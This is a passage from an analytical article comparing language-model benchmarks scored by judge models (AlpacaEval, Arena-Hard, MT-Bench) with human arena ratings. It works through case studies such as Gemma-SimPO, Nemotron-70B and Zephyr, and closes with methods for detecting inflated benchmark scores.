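Places don't show how large the improvement was, and Meng and colleagues did not report the ratings behind them, but later arena tables include both models. In the 5 December 2025 ranking in LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the original model has 1264 points and the tuned model 1278, a gain of 14 points, give or take about 8. On hard prompts alone, LMArena's ratings of 16 October 2025 were 1251 and 1267, a gain of 16 points, give or take about 12. In the December ranking, 14 points separate 177th place from 167th, so a rise of eleven places can reflect a small difference in rating.

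The Elo formula converts the benchmark gains to about 160 rating points on AlpacaEval 2 and 129 on Arena-Hard. Subtracting the gains in voters' ratings leaves 146 and 113 points of inflation. A true gain of 160 points would mean people preferred the tuned model to the original 72% of the time, but the arena ratings imply about 52%. AlpacaEval 2 also implies that the tuned Gemma leads GPT-4 Turbo by about 133 points, while voters on hard prompts rated Gemma 44 points lower.

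### How much of the gap any improvement would produce

These subtractions exaggerate the effect of training on the judge's preferences, because judge benchmarks also spread ordinary models further apart than the arena does. A table on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists benchmark scores beside arena ratings from 15 May 2024. It includes small and large versions of Meta's Llama models, which differ mainly in size. The table below compares the gaps between their win rates, converted into rating points, with the gaps in LMArena's 2025 ratings.

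| Pair | Arena-Hard gap | Arena gap, hard prompts | AlpacaEval 2 gap, length-controlled | Arena gap, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat, 7B and 70B | 174 | 63 | 192 | 63 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, 8B and 70B | 172 | 61 | 99 | 53 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, before and after SimPO | 129 | 16 | 160 | 14 |

The gap between the Llama models is about 2.8 times as large on Arena-Hard as among human voters, and two to three times as large on AlpacaEval 2. Noise in human votes must explain some of this, along with Arena-Hard's harder prompts and the extra weight it gives to heavy losses. Together, these effects are larger than the consistency of GPT-4's verdicts alone might suggest.

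For Gemma, the judge's gap is 8 times the voters' gap on Arena-Hard and 11 times on AlpacaEval 2. If Gemma's benchmark gains had translated into arena points at the same rate as the Llama models' gains, the tuned model would have gained about 46 points on hard prompts and 50 to 85 on all prompts. It gained 16 and 14, which leaves about 30 points unexplained on hard prompts and 40 to 70 on all prompts. The conversion rate is uncertain because it comes from only two pairs of models, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of three or more to explain Gemma's smaller gains.

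### Nemotron-70B, tuned on human preferences

If training on GPT-4's preferences caused all of Gemma's excess, a model tuned on human preferences should not show one. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct is a good test because NVIDIA tuned it with the reward model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference. NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct* (2024) lists the labels on that dataset's roughly 20,000 training examples as human.

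On 1 October 2024 the model was first on all three judge benchmarks.

| Model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the starting model | 55.7 | 38.1 | 8.22 |
| Nemotron-70B | 85.0 | 57.6 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 79.3 | 57.5 | 8.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 79.2 | 52.4 | 8.81 |

The lead over GPT-4o on AlpacaEval 2 is a tenth of a point, and each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the two models were level on that benchmark. The gain over the starting model is clear, at 262 rating points on Arena-Hard and 138 on AlpacaEval 2.

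NVIDIA said the three benchmarks were known to predict a model's arena rating. By 24 October, Nemotron was rated 1267 and ranked 9th in the arena, or 26th after adjustment for style. In LMArena's hard-prompts ratings of October 2025, Nemotron has 1305 points and its starting model has 1294. In the December ratings for all prompts, they have 1297 and 1293. Both differences are within the margin of error. Based on the Llama models' conversion rates, the expected gain was more than 90 points on hard prompts and at least 45 overall.

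By simple subtraction, Nemotron's scores are inflated by about 250 points on Arena-Hard, more than twice Gemma's inflation, and by 134 points on AlpacaEval 2, close to Gemma's. GPT-4, the judge, did not label Nemotron's preference data, so inflation of this size can occur without preference labels from the judge.

Some of the Arena-Hard figure comes from comparing an unadjusted score with adjusted votes. LMArena does not state whether its 2025 ratings include style control, but they probably do. In the October table, about 20 models that predate Nemotron rank above it, which fits its 2024 rank with style control (26th) much better than its rank without it (9th). Nemotron's answers on MT-Bench were 27% longer than its starting model's, and the gap between the two ranks suggests that voters liked its style too. Its unadjusted gain in the arena was therefore probably larger than 4 or 11 points.

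The same caution applies to Gemma. After tuning, its answers were 17% longer on AlpacaEval 2 and 27% longer on Arena-Hard, and style control would remove any credit that voters gave it for the extra length. The AlpacaEval 2 comparison is fairer for both models because that win rate already adjusts for length, though not for formatting.

It is less clear why human labels led to so much inflation. The reward model, which NVIDIA built from a Llama chat model, may have kept some preferences that language models share. The cause may also be ordinary over-optimisation, in which reinforcement learning exploited errors in the reward model that GPT-4 Turbo happens to make too. Or the people who labelled HelpSteer2-Preference may value different things from arena visitors. The published scores aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

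The judge and the voters also disagreed about how Nemotron compares with another company's model. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, an undated collection of the benchmark's verdicts, Nemotron averages 0.715 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet averages 0.714. In October 2025, voters on hard prompts rated that Claude model 88 points higher than Nemotron, so Nemotron would win about 38% of contests between them. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, tends to rank Claude models lower than voters do, which may account for part of this gap.

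### Starling-7B-alpha and Phi-3-mini on MT-Bench

In November 2023, Zhu, Frick and colleagues introduced Starling-7B-alpha in *Starling-LM-7B-alpha*. They trained a reward model on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4, and used it to tune an existing open model, OpenChat-3.5. The model's score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 also graded, rose from 7.81 to 8.09, just above Claude 2's 8.06, and they reported that only GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo had scored higher. They noted in a footnote to *starling-lm* that the score relied on GPT-4 and that "further human evaluation is needed".

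In December 2023, Chiang and colleagues used human votes from the Arena to rate OpenChat-3.5 at 1077 and Starling, which was tuned from it, at 1083. Starling's win rate on the first version of AlpacaEval was 92.0%, up from 88.5% for OpenChat-3.5, which is equivalent to a gain of about 69 rating points. Subtracting the 6-point gain in the Arena leaves about 63 points of inflation. In LMArena's December 2025 ratings, which are based on more votes, Starling has 1168 points and OpenChat-3.5 has 1182. The 14-point difference is barely larger than its margin of error of 13 points, but there is no sign that people preferred the tuned model.

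This anomaly is smaller than it seems, because the first AlpacaEval widened the gaps between models even more than its successor did. The 7B and 70B versions of Llama-2-chat were 283 points apart on it, but only 52 apart in the arena in May 2024. At that rate, Starling's 69 points would correspond to about 13 in the arena. There were too few votes in December 2023 to distinguish 13 points from 6, though the later ratings suggest a shortfall.

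In the arena ratings of 15 May 2024, which are based on human votes, Claude 2.0 had 1133 points and Starling had 1092, which means that Claude would win about 56% of the time. Two other benchmarks from the same period also ranked Claude higher. Claude scored 24% on Arena-Hard and Starling scored 12.8%, while their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 28.2% and 14.7%. Both benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a model closely related to the one that had ranked Starling's training data.

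MT-Bench's format may therefore explain the mismatch better than GPT-4's preferences do. A lead of 0.03 is meaningless on such a small test, and MT-Bench doesn't separate models that score around 8 well. A later version, Starling-LM-7B-beta, scored 8.12, only 0.03 more than its predecessor, but its arena rating was 26 points higher and its Arena-Hard score rose to 23%.

MT-Bench shows the same weakness with Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters. In Hugging Face's table for May 2024, the long-input version of Phi-3-mini scores 8.38 on MT-Bench, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 8.39. Human votes gave Phi-3-mini a rating of 1053 and GPT-3.5 Turbo a rating of 1120. Arena-Hard scores put the two models in the same order as the votes, with 15.4% for Phi-3-mini and 24.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

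Phi-3-mini is at most a suggestive case of score inflation. Its synthetic training text might explain its MT-Bench score, but Microsoft has not publicly identified the model that wrote that text, so the link to GPT-4 is a guess. MT-Bench's large share of maths and reasoning questions may also have favoured Phi-3-mini, which did well on school maths for its size, with 69.5% on GSM8K.

### Zephyr-7B-beta and Llama-2-70B-chat on AlpacaEval

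Zephyr-7B-beta combines distillation with preference tuning, and both steps used OpenAI models. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on UltraChat, a collection of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The resulting model picked up phrases from GPT-3.5 Turbo, such as "I don't have personal experiences", and began answers with them even when a user asked how to clean a car, so the researchers filtered the dialogues down to about 200,000. They then used DPO on the binarized version of UltraFeedback, whose preferences came from GPT-4's ratings.

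In October 2023, Zephyr scored 90.6% on the first AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 was the judge, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 89.4%. The scores have standard errors of about one point, so they are a tie. Human voters, however, favored GPT-3.5 Turbo. In December 2023, Zephyr's rating from those votes was 1045, compared with 1106 for the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By May 2024 the ratings were 1056 and 1110, so people would prefer GPT-3.5 Turbo about 58% of the time. Tunstall and colleagues, who developed Zephyr, had urged care with the AlpacaEval result because its prompts might not represent real use.

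The results for Llama-2-70B-chat make it much less clear that training on the judge's preferences inflated Zephyr's score. Meta tuned Llama-2-70B-chat with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback, and it scored even higher than Zephyr on the same benchmark, at 92.7%. Its arena rating in May 2024 was 1094, also below GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

Converting the scores to rating points makes the two cases comparable. AlpacaEval put Zephyr 24 points ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while voters put it 54 behind, a gap of 78. It put Llama-2-70B-chat 71 points ahead, while voters put it 16 behind, a gap of 87. These figures are rough because, near 90%, one percentage point is worth about 20 rating points. Still, the benchmark overrated Llama, which was trained on human feedback, about as much as Zephyr, which was trained on GPT-4's. Cohere's Command R also scored 90.6%, the same as Zephyr, although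 its arena rating was 92 points higher. By then the benchmark could hardly separate good chatbots, since most of them beat its old baseline nine times out of ten.

Answer length explains much of the mismatch between AlpacaEval scores and human votes. When the scores are adjusted for length, GPT-3.5 Turbo (79.2%) ranks above Zephyr (76.3%) and Llama-2-70B-chat (74.1%), as it does with voters. But Command R falls to 61.9%, below all three, even though voters rated it above them.

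Zephyr also stays ahead of Llama-2-70B-chat after the length adjustment, though voters rated it 38 points lower in May 2024. It scores higher on MT-Bench too, with 7.34 to Llama's 6.86, which the Zephyr paper's abstract presents as a main result. A general preference for long answers can't explain this reversal, since it remains after the length adjustment. Maths and coding are also unlikely explanations, because Tunstall and colleagues found Zephyr weak at both.

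One possible explanation is a bias particular to the original GPT-4, which rated Zephyr's training data and also judged MT-Bench and the first AlpacaEval. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, Llama-2-70B-chat is slightly ahead again, with 14.7% to Zephyr's 13.2%. Similarly, Starling beat Claude 2 under GPT-4 but lost clearly under GPT-4 Turbo. The controlled experiments by Li and colleagues also support this explanation, because preference leakage was much weaker when the judge was a related model rather than the generator itself. But the baselines, prompts and scoring methods changed along with the judge, and the first AlpacaEval was nearly saturated. Having both judges score the same answers would settle the question at little cost.

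### Vicuna's place on two leaderboards

Li and colleagues looked for preference leakage on public leaderboards by ranking the 41 models that they took from both AlpacaEval 2 and the arena, once for each leaderboard, and comparing the results. They tested Vicuna, a family of LLaMA models trained on users' conversations with ChatGPT. AlpacaEval 2 ranked its 7B, 13B and 33B versions an average of 1.33 places higher than the arena did. It ranked its own judge, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo, 1.00 place higher.

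Li and colleagues conclude that preference leakage has a substantial effect on real leaderboards, larger than that of a judge's preference for its own answers. The evidence is too weak to support this. The average shift of 1.33 places comes from a total of four places across three models, and the comparison figure comes from one model that moved one place. The three models are versions of Vicuna that share most of their training data, so they are hardly independent tests. Neighbours in the ranking may also be almost equal. In May 2024, for example, Vicuna-33B's arena rating was one point above Llama-2-70B-chat's.

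The comparison also lacks a control group, because Li and colleagues do not report how far unrelated models moved. The May 2024 table on Hugging Face has both human-vote and benchmark figures for 31 of the same models, and some of them moved much further. Command R ranked 12th with voters and 26th by length-controlled win rate, while Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B ranked 11th with voters and 5th by win rate. Of the three Vicuna models, one kept its rank and two moved up one place. A shift of 1.33 places is indistinguishable from chance when ranks ordinarily move this much.

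Li and colleagues say they did not go further because few developers document which model they distilled from, and scoring every entry again with other judges would be expensive. Their controlled experiments are far better evidence of leakage than this comparison.

### Why newer cases are hard to find

Since 2025, researchers have continued to raise scores on judge benchmarks, but few of their models have arena ratings. Wizwand's *Textual understanding on Arena-Hard*, a page that collects published results, lists an Arena-Hard score of 67.1% for Gemma-2-9B-it trained with Uni-DPO, a method from June 2025. SimPO had raised the same model to 59.1%. The Uni-DPO score is a gain of about 188 rating points over the original model. LMArena's October 2025 table includes the SimPO version but no Uni-DPO version, so nobody can tell how much of the extra gain human voters would notice.

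The models with the most extreme recent scores, Liu and colleagues' Llama student and Gu and colleagues' Gemma 2 2B, also have no reported arena ratings. Academic groups usually train small models to test a method, and have less reason than a company to host one for thousands of voters.

Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards as a public dataset, which could provide better human-vote figures for the older cases. A researcher could replace the 2025 ratings used here for Gemma and Nemotron with those from September and October 2024, and check how much style control changes them.

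The table below gives the main figures for each case. Rows with an arrow show a model before and after tuning, and the other rows compare two finished models.

| Model | Source of training answers or preferences | Judge benchmark | Arena rating | Link to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO | Its own answers, ranked by ArmoRM | AlpacaEval 2: 51.1 → 72.4; Arena-Hard: 40.8 → 59.1 (Sept 2024) | 1264 → 1278 (Dec 2025) | Indirect, through GPT-4 ratings in ArmoRM's training data |
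| Starling-7B-alpha | GPT-4's rankings | MT-Bench: 7.81 → 8.09; Claude 2: 8.06 (Nov 2023) | 1077 → 1083 (Dec 2023); 1092, Claude 2.0: 1133 (May 2024) | Direct |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | GPT-3.5 Turbo's dialogues and GPT-4's ratings | AlpacaEval 1: 90.6; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 89.4 (Oct 2023) | 1056; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1110 (May 2024) | Direct |
| Vicuna 7B, 13B and 33B | Conversations with ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2: 1.33 places above arena rank, on average (undated) | 1011, 1050 and 1095 (May 2024) | Same model family |
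| Phi-3-mini | Partly synthetic text from an unnamed model | MT-Bench: 8.38; GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version: 8.39 (May 2024) | 1053; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1120 (May 2024) | Unknown |
| Nemotron-70B | Human preferences | AlpacaEval 2: 38.1 → 57.6; Arena-Hard: 55.7 → 85.0 (Oct 2024) | 1293 → 1297 (Dec 2025) | None in the preference labels |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | Human preferences | AlpacaEval 1: 92.7; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 89.4 (Oct 2023) | 1094; GPT-3.5 Turbo: 1110 (May 2024) | None documented |

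## How benchmark ranks and arena ranks drift apart

Benchmarks scored by a judge model tend to agree most closely with the arena when they are new, because their makers test them on existing models, which nobody could have tuned for them. Developers then tune models to raise their scores, the tuned models move into the top places, and the makers correct the scoring or publish a new version.

### From launch to replacement

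AlpacaEval's first version, from May 2023, could soon barely separate good chatbots. In Hugging Face's table from May 2024, 15 of the 25 models with both a score on that version and an arena rating had win rates above 90%. AlpacaEval 2 used GPT-4 Turbo as both a stronger baseline and a new judge, and in January 2024 Snorkel's tuned Mistral-7B took second place on it. By April the maintainers had added the length-controlled win rate. This corrected one bias, but within months Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO scored far above a newer GPT-4 Turbo on the corrected measure. The official table has not changed since December 2024.

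Arena-Hard v0.1 appeared in April 2024. LMSYS said that a good benchmark needs fresh prompts, and it promised frequent new versions. In the Arena-Hard paper, Li and colleagues presented the method as a way to update a benchmark continuously without human work. But developers were still reporting scores on the original 500 prompts in October 2024, when Nemotron-70B overtook GPT-4o. Version 2 followed in 2025. By March 2026, the Llama model that Liu and colleagues trained on a judge's scores had reached about 90% on version 2's creative writing prompts.

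### What the 89.1% figure measured

At launch, LMSYS reported that Arena-Hard v0.1 had 89.1% agreement with the arena, compared with 81.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 26.1% for MT-Bench. Agreement is the average score over all pairs of models that arena votes can separate with confidence. A pair scores +1 if the benchmark confidently ranks the two models in the same order as the voters, −1 if it confidently reverses them, and 0 if it cannot separate them. A figure of 89.1% could therefore mean that the benchmark matched the voters on 89.1% of pairs and could not separate the rest, or that it matched them on about 94.5% and reversed about 5.5%.

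MT-Bench's low figure reflects uncertainty more than error. Its scores separated only 22.6% of all model pairs with confidence, but its overall ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the arena's.

LMSYS also treated each benchmark as a forecast of which model in a pair voters would rank higher. Arena-Hard, which cost $25 per model, had a forecasting error of 0.07, slightly lower than the 0.08 for a random sample of 20,000 human votes.

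However, the result covers only 20 models, ranked by the arena's English-language votes in April 2024, and one judge. When Claude 3 Opus judged instead of GPT-4 Turbo, agreement fell to 66.7%. The 20 models included Vicuna-33B, Starling-7B-alpha and Tulu-2-DPO-70B, which had all learned from OpenAI models' answers or ratings, but nobody had tuned any of them for Arena-Hard, because it did not exist yet. Snorkel's tuned Mistral scored 20.7% on the benchmark's first leaderboard, compared with 12.6% for its starting model, a gap of about 103 rating points. But it was not among the 20 models LMSYS used to calculate agreement.

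Benchmark and arena ranks agree closely across ordinary models, partly because a better model tends to improve in many ways at once, including ways that raise the judge's score. Tuning for the judge can raise that score without the other improvements, so the agreement measured on ordinary models does not apply to the tuned model.

An average over pairs also hides large errors about single models. Suppose a benchmark ranks 20 models perfectly, then ranks an added tuned model eight places too high. The 21 models form 210 pairs, of which eight are in the wrong order, so agreement is still (202 − 8)/210, or 92%.

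### Rank correlations in 2024 and 2025

Nobody seems to have regularly published agreement figures for any of these benchmarks, but figures from individual dates give a rough picture. The table uses Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Date of arena ranking | Models | Benchmark | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 20 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.94 |
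| April 2024 | 20 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.91 |
| May 2024 | 25 | AlpacaEval 1 | 0.67 |
| May 2024 | 25 | AlpacaEval 2, raw | 0.82 |
| May 2024 | 25 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.87 |
| April 2025 | 23 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.91 |
| April 2025 | 23 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.75 |
| October 2025 | 30 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | 0.83 |

The first two rows are LMSYS's own figures. The May 2024 rows are calculated from Hugging Face's table, using the same 25 models each time:

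- four versions of GPT-4 and three of GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Claude 1, 2.0 and 2.1, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Command R
- Llama-2-chat in three sizes, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, Mixtral-8x7B, Mistral Medium and Yi-34B
- Vicuna 7B and 33B, WizardLM-13B, Tulu-2-DPO-70B, and Zephyr alpha and beta

Each revision of AlpacaEval brought its ranking of these models closer to the voters' ranking, so the corrections did help.

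Models trained on GPT-4's preferences do not explain why AlpacaEval 1 agreed so poorly with voters. Removing Tulu-2 and the two Zephyrs, which all learned from GPT-4's ratings, raises the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.69. Also removing Vicuna and WizardLM, which learned from ChatGPT's text, lowers it to 0.62. Gemini 1.0 Pro affects the correlation more than any of these models. Voters ranked it 8th and AlpacaEval 1 ranked it 23rd, and removing it alone raises the correlation to 0.74. Tulu-2 still shows a large gap, ranking 4th on the benchmark and 15th with voters.

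The April 2025 figures come from *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025), which used the arena's style-controlled ranking. Liu, Liu and Cohan found that every benchmark they tested agreed with the arena less than its makers had reported at release. They suggested that stronger models are harder to rank, and their data support this. Among the 11 models that voters ranked highest, the correlation is about 0.37 for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 0.51 for Arena-Hard, compared with 0.74 and 0.87 among the other 12. Most of the 23 models are standard releases from large developers, so small teams tuning for the benchmark cannot have caused much of the decline.

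The last row compares Stanford AIMS Lab's collection of Arena-Hard v0.1 verdicts with LMArena's hard-prompts ratings of 16 October 2025. It covers 30 of the 36 highest-scoring entries, leaving out a duplicate and models without a rating. Agreement is again worse near the top, with a correlation of 0.40 among the 17 highest-scoring models and 0.64 among the other 13. Both correlations are rough because the groups are small.

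Tuning visibly affects this last comparison. Nemotron-70B is 4th of the 30 on the benchmark and 17th with voters, and removing it raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.86. But the models the judge underrated most are standard ones. Claude 3 Opus is 20th on the benchmark and 9th with voters, and Llama-3.1-405B is 17th on the benchmark and joint 6th with voters.

### Ageing judges and baselines

A benchmark can lose accuracy even if nobody tunes for it, because its judge and baseline stay the same while the models improve. GPT-4 Turbo, which judges AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1, had the third-highest arena rating in Hugging Face's table of May 2024. By October 2025 it ranked 107th on LMArena's hard prompts. A judge may struggle to tell which of two answers is better when both are better than its own. GPT-4.1, the default judge for Arena-Hard v2.0, was already 58 points behind the leader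 in October 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records much newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, joining the text ranking in September 2026.

Replacing the judge does not reliably fix the problem. When Liu, Liu and Cohan used GPT-4o with simpler instructions to judge answers to Arena-Hard's prompts, the correlation with the style-controlled arena ranking was 0.911, compared with 0.905 for the original setup. The correlation with the arena ranking without style control was also 0.911, slightly lower than the original setup's 0.936.

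*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested successive judges from the same families against human-labelled datasets. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release of MiniMax's model to the next, and none of the nine changes was statistically significant. Of three newer models, GLM-5.1 was the best judge on one dataset, MiniMax-M2.7 on another and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of arena votes. Benchmark makers would therefore have to check a new judge against human votes on the kind of prompts their benchmark uses.

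The baseline also affects the ranking. A baseline much stronger or weaker than the other models wins or loses nearly every comparison, which gives little information about how those models rank against one another. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this effect with 22 models on Arena-Hard v2's prompts. They used each model in turn as the baseline and five open-weight models as judges, then compared the resulting rankings with arena scores from September 2025.

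Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation was 0.58 when Qwen3-32B was the baseline, but only 0.32 when the baseline was o3, the strongest model. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat all the other models. They recommend a baseline of middling strength, which benchmark makers would have to replace as models improve.

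Most of the disagreement with voters would remain even with a better baseline. Averaged over all 22 baselines, the correlation between the judge's and voters' rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.51 depending on the judge, which means they agreed on the order of only about 67% to 76% of model pairs. Comparing every pair of models directly, with no baseline, gave almost the same range, 0.33 to 0.51.

These figures are not directly comparable with the table above, because Kendall correlations are usually lower than Spearman correlations. A Kendall correlation of 0.34 to 0.51 corresponds very roughly to a Spearman correlation of 0.5 to 0.7. The 22 models were also fairly close in strength, and the study did not use the benchmark's official judge. For these reasons, the study does not show that Arena-Hard v2 agrees with voters less than v0.1 did.

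Part of the disagreement is sampling error. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated that even with the best baseline, a benchmark needs more than 1,000 prompts to detect a modest difference between two models, where one does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, and Arena-Hard v2 has only 750 prompts.

### Changes in the arena's voters and prompts

The arena ranking used for comparison also shifts as the arena's visitors and their questions change. *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. Arena-Hard v0.1's prompts are in English, and LMSYS calculated the 89.1% figure from English-language votes. A comparison with today's overall ranking would therefore show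 less agreement even if the benchmark and the voters' tastes had stayed the same.

The site's operators change how they collect votes too. In March 2026 they began converting 10% of direct chats with a single model into contests between two models, and Arena has counted these votes in its rankings since 12 May. The converted chats have longer queries, harder prompts and more coding. Their votes also introduced two new biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the company whose model wrote the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrects for both statistically. In June it also started a separate ranking of AI agents, and one measure in that ranking has relied on a language-model judge since October. Because some figures on the site are therefore not human verdicts, a check on a judge benchmark should use the text ranking, which still relies on votes.

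Voters' standards probably matter less than the prompts. Chen and colleagues found that for 14 pairs of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. If the arena counts such votes as ties, the increase pulls ratings together slightly. The implied lead of a model that wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner would shrink from about 59 points to 54. This could make a benchmark's gaps between models look a little more exaggerated, but it would not change their order.

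Twenty of the 25 models in the May 2024 comparison also appear in LMArena's hard-prompts table of October 2025. Their arena rankings on the two dates correlate at 0.94, even though the May 2024 ranking covers all prompts and the October 2025 ranking only hard ones. For the same 20 models, length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 correlates at 0.88 with the earlier ranking and 0.90 with the later one. Changes in the arena therefore do not explain AlpacaEval 2's low correlation in April 2025, at least for older models. Newer models faced a different mix of prompts, and their ratings may depend more on that mix.

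### The dispute over training on arena data

Developers can also tune for the arena itself. *The Leaderboard Illusion* argues that companies with more arena data can overfit to it, and estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of that data and Google 19.2%. Several of the researchers were at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. To test how much arena data helps, the team fine-tuned three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps. Arena battles made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and Cohere's own instruction data made up the rest.

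GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to Arena-Hard's 500 prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, a gain of about 204 rating points. The researchers called this a conservative estimate because they had not optimised the training. They took the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena.

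The arena's operators rejected the conclusion. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, with no human labels, and concludes that the experiment is not evidence of a 112% gain in the arena.

LMArena is right about this. The researchers justified using Arena-Hard by citing a 98.6% correlation between its ranking and the arena's. But that figure, like the 89.1%, describes models that nobody had tuned for the benchmark, while the researchers deliberately trained theirs on data from the same source as the benchmark's prompts. The MMLU scores don't settle the matter either, because a chatbot can give more helpful answers without knowing more facts.

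The experiment shows that a judge benchmark's score can rise by 200 points when the training data resembles its prompts. Some of this gain may come from useful practice, since arena visitors repeat prompts. The same study found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. Some may also come from distillation. GPT-4o was the judge, and if the training examples included answers from arena battles, OpenAI's models would have written many of those answers. Without human votes on the three models, nobody can tell how much of the gain was inflation.

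The two sides also disagree about private testing. The researchers counted 27 versions of Meta's models in the arena before Llama 4's release and argued that publishing only the best result inflates a rating. This is the same selection effect as picking the best of several answers, except that voters do the scoring instead of a judge. LMArena puts the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. Eleven points is small compared with the gaps on judge benchmarks, but close to the 14 points that Gemma-2-9B-it gained in the arena from SimPO tuning.

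### Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B

The cause of a gap can be hard to identify, as with two 2025 models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Google's Gemma-3-27B. They reportedly score 38.2% and 12.0% on Arena-Hard v2's hard prompts, a difference of about 260 rating points. The source, judge and style setting of these scores are unconfirmed, so the comparison is provisional. If the error margins are about two percentage points, as on similar Arena-Hard results, the difference is uncertain by about 35 rating points either way.

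Human voters rated Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B almost equally. In LMArena's hard-prompts ratings of October 2025, Qwen had 1361 ± 16 points from only 1,214 votes, and Gemma had 1359 ± 6 from 15,781 votes. Qwen's 2-point lead has a margin of error of about 17, so its true lead is probably below 20. Judge benchmarks exaggerate ordinary differences too, but even at the 2.8-to-1 ratio of the Llama models on Arena-Hard v0.1, a benchmark gap of 260 points would correspond to about 93 points in the arena.

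Qwen3-32B has no documented training link to GPT-4.1 or to Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other possible judge. Favouritism within a model family is also a poor explanation, since neither judge is related to Qwen, and Gemini comes from the same company as Gemma.

More likely, the judge and the voters value reasoning differently. Qwen3 models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, or answer directly, and the benchmark and the arena may have used different modes. Voters do not always prefer the reasoning mode. On LMArena, the larger Qwen3-235B-A22B scores 1388 points, and a version labelled "no-thinking" scores 1415. On technical prompts, a judge may give more credit for a correct solution than voters who cannot easily check it. If so, the benchmark would be the better guide to correctness.

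Gemma's arena rating could also be the inflated one if Google used its large share of arena data to tune the model for voters, but there is no direct evidence that it did. Neither model has scores from before and after a known change in training, so the 260-point gap does not measure inflation.

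## Detecting and correcting inflated scores

A developer who has just tuned a model can get scores from before and after tuning, which Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B lack. The developer can then score both versions in other ways to test whether the benchmark gain is inflated.

### A second judge

The cheapest way to get new evidence is to add a second judge from an unrelated model family. The developer saves both versions' answers to the benchmark prompts and has the second judge grade them with the same baseline and instructions. At Arena-Hard's price of about $25 per model, grading both versions costs about $50.

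Suppose tuning raises a model's win rate from 30% to 50% with the first judge, but only from 30% to 42% with the second. The gains are 20 and 12 points, so 8 points may be bias specific to the first judge. The other 12 may be real improvement, bias that both judges share, or both.

The 8 points are also uncertain, because judges differ in how far apart they place any two models. On AlpacaEval's instructions, Dubois and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-4 led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 10.9 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 5.4 with Mistral Large and 3.8 with Claude 3 Opus. Two judges can therefore differ by seven points on the gap between two ordinary commercial models. Having both judges score a few reference models shows how much disagreement is normal. If the second judge's gaps are usually 60% as wide as the first's, a gain of 20 points with the first judge should shrink to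 12 with the second, and the 8-point difference is no evidence of bias.

Like the preference leakage score, this comparison has to keep the evaluated model fixed and change the judge, or a strong model will look like a favoured one. Awuni and colleagues found that Qwen appeared to favour itself by 16.0 percentage points and Yi not at all (−0.4) when they compared one judge's support for different families. Both figures were 7.6 points when they compared different judges' support for the same family.

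They also found that 55.4% of verdicts changed when the two answers swapped places. A developer should therefore run every comparison in both orders. Counting the changed verdicts as ties cancels the effect of position, but it also hides any real preference in those pairs, which shrinks the measured gains.

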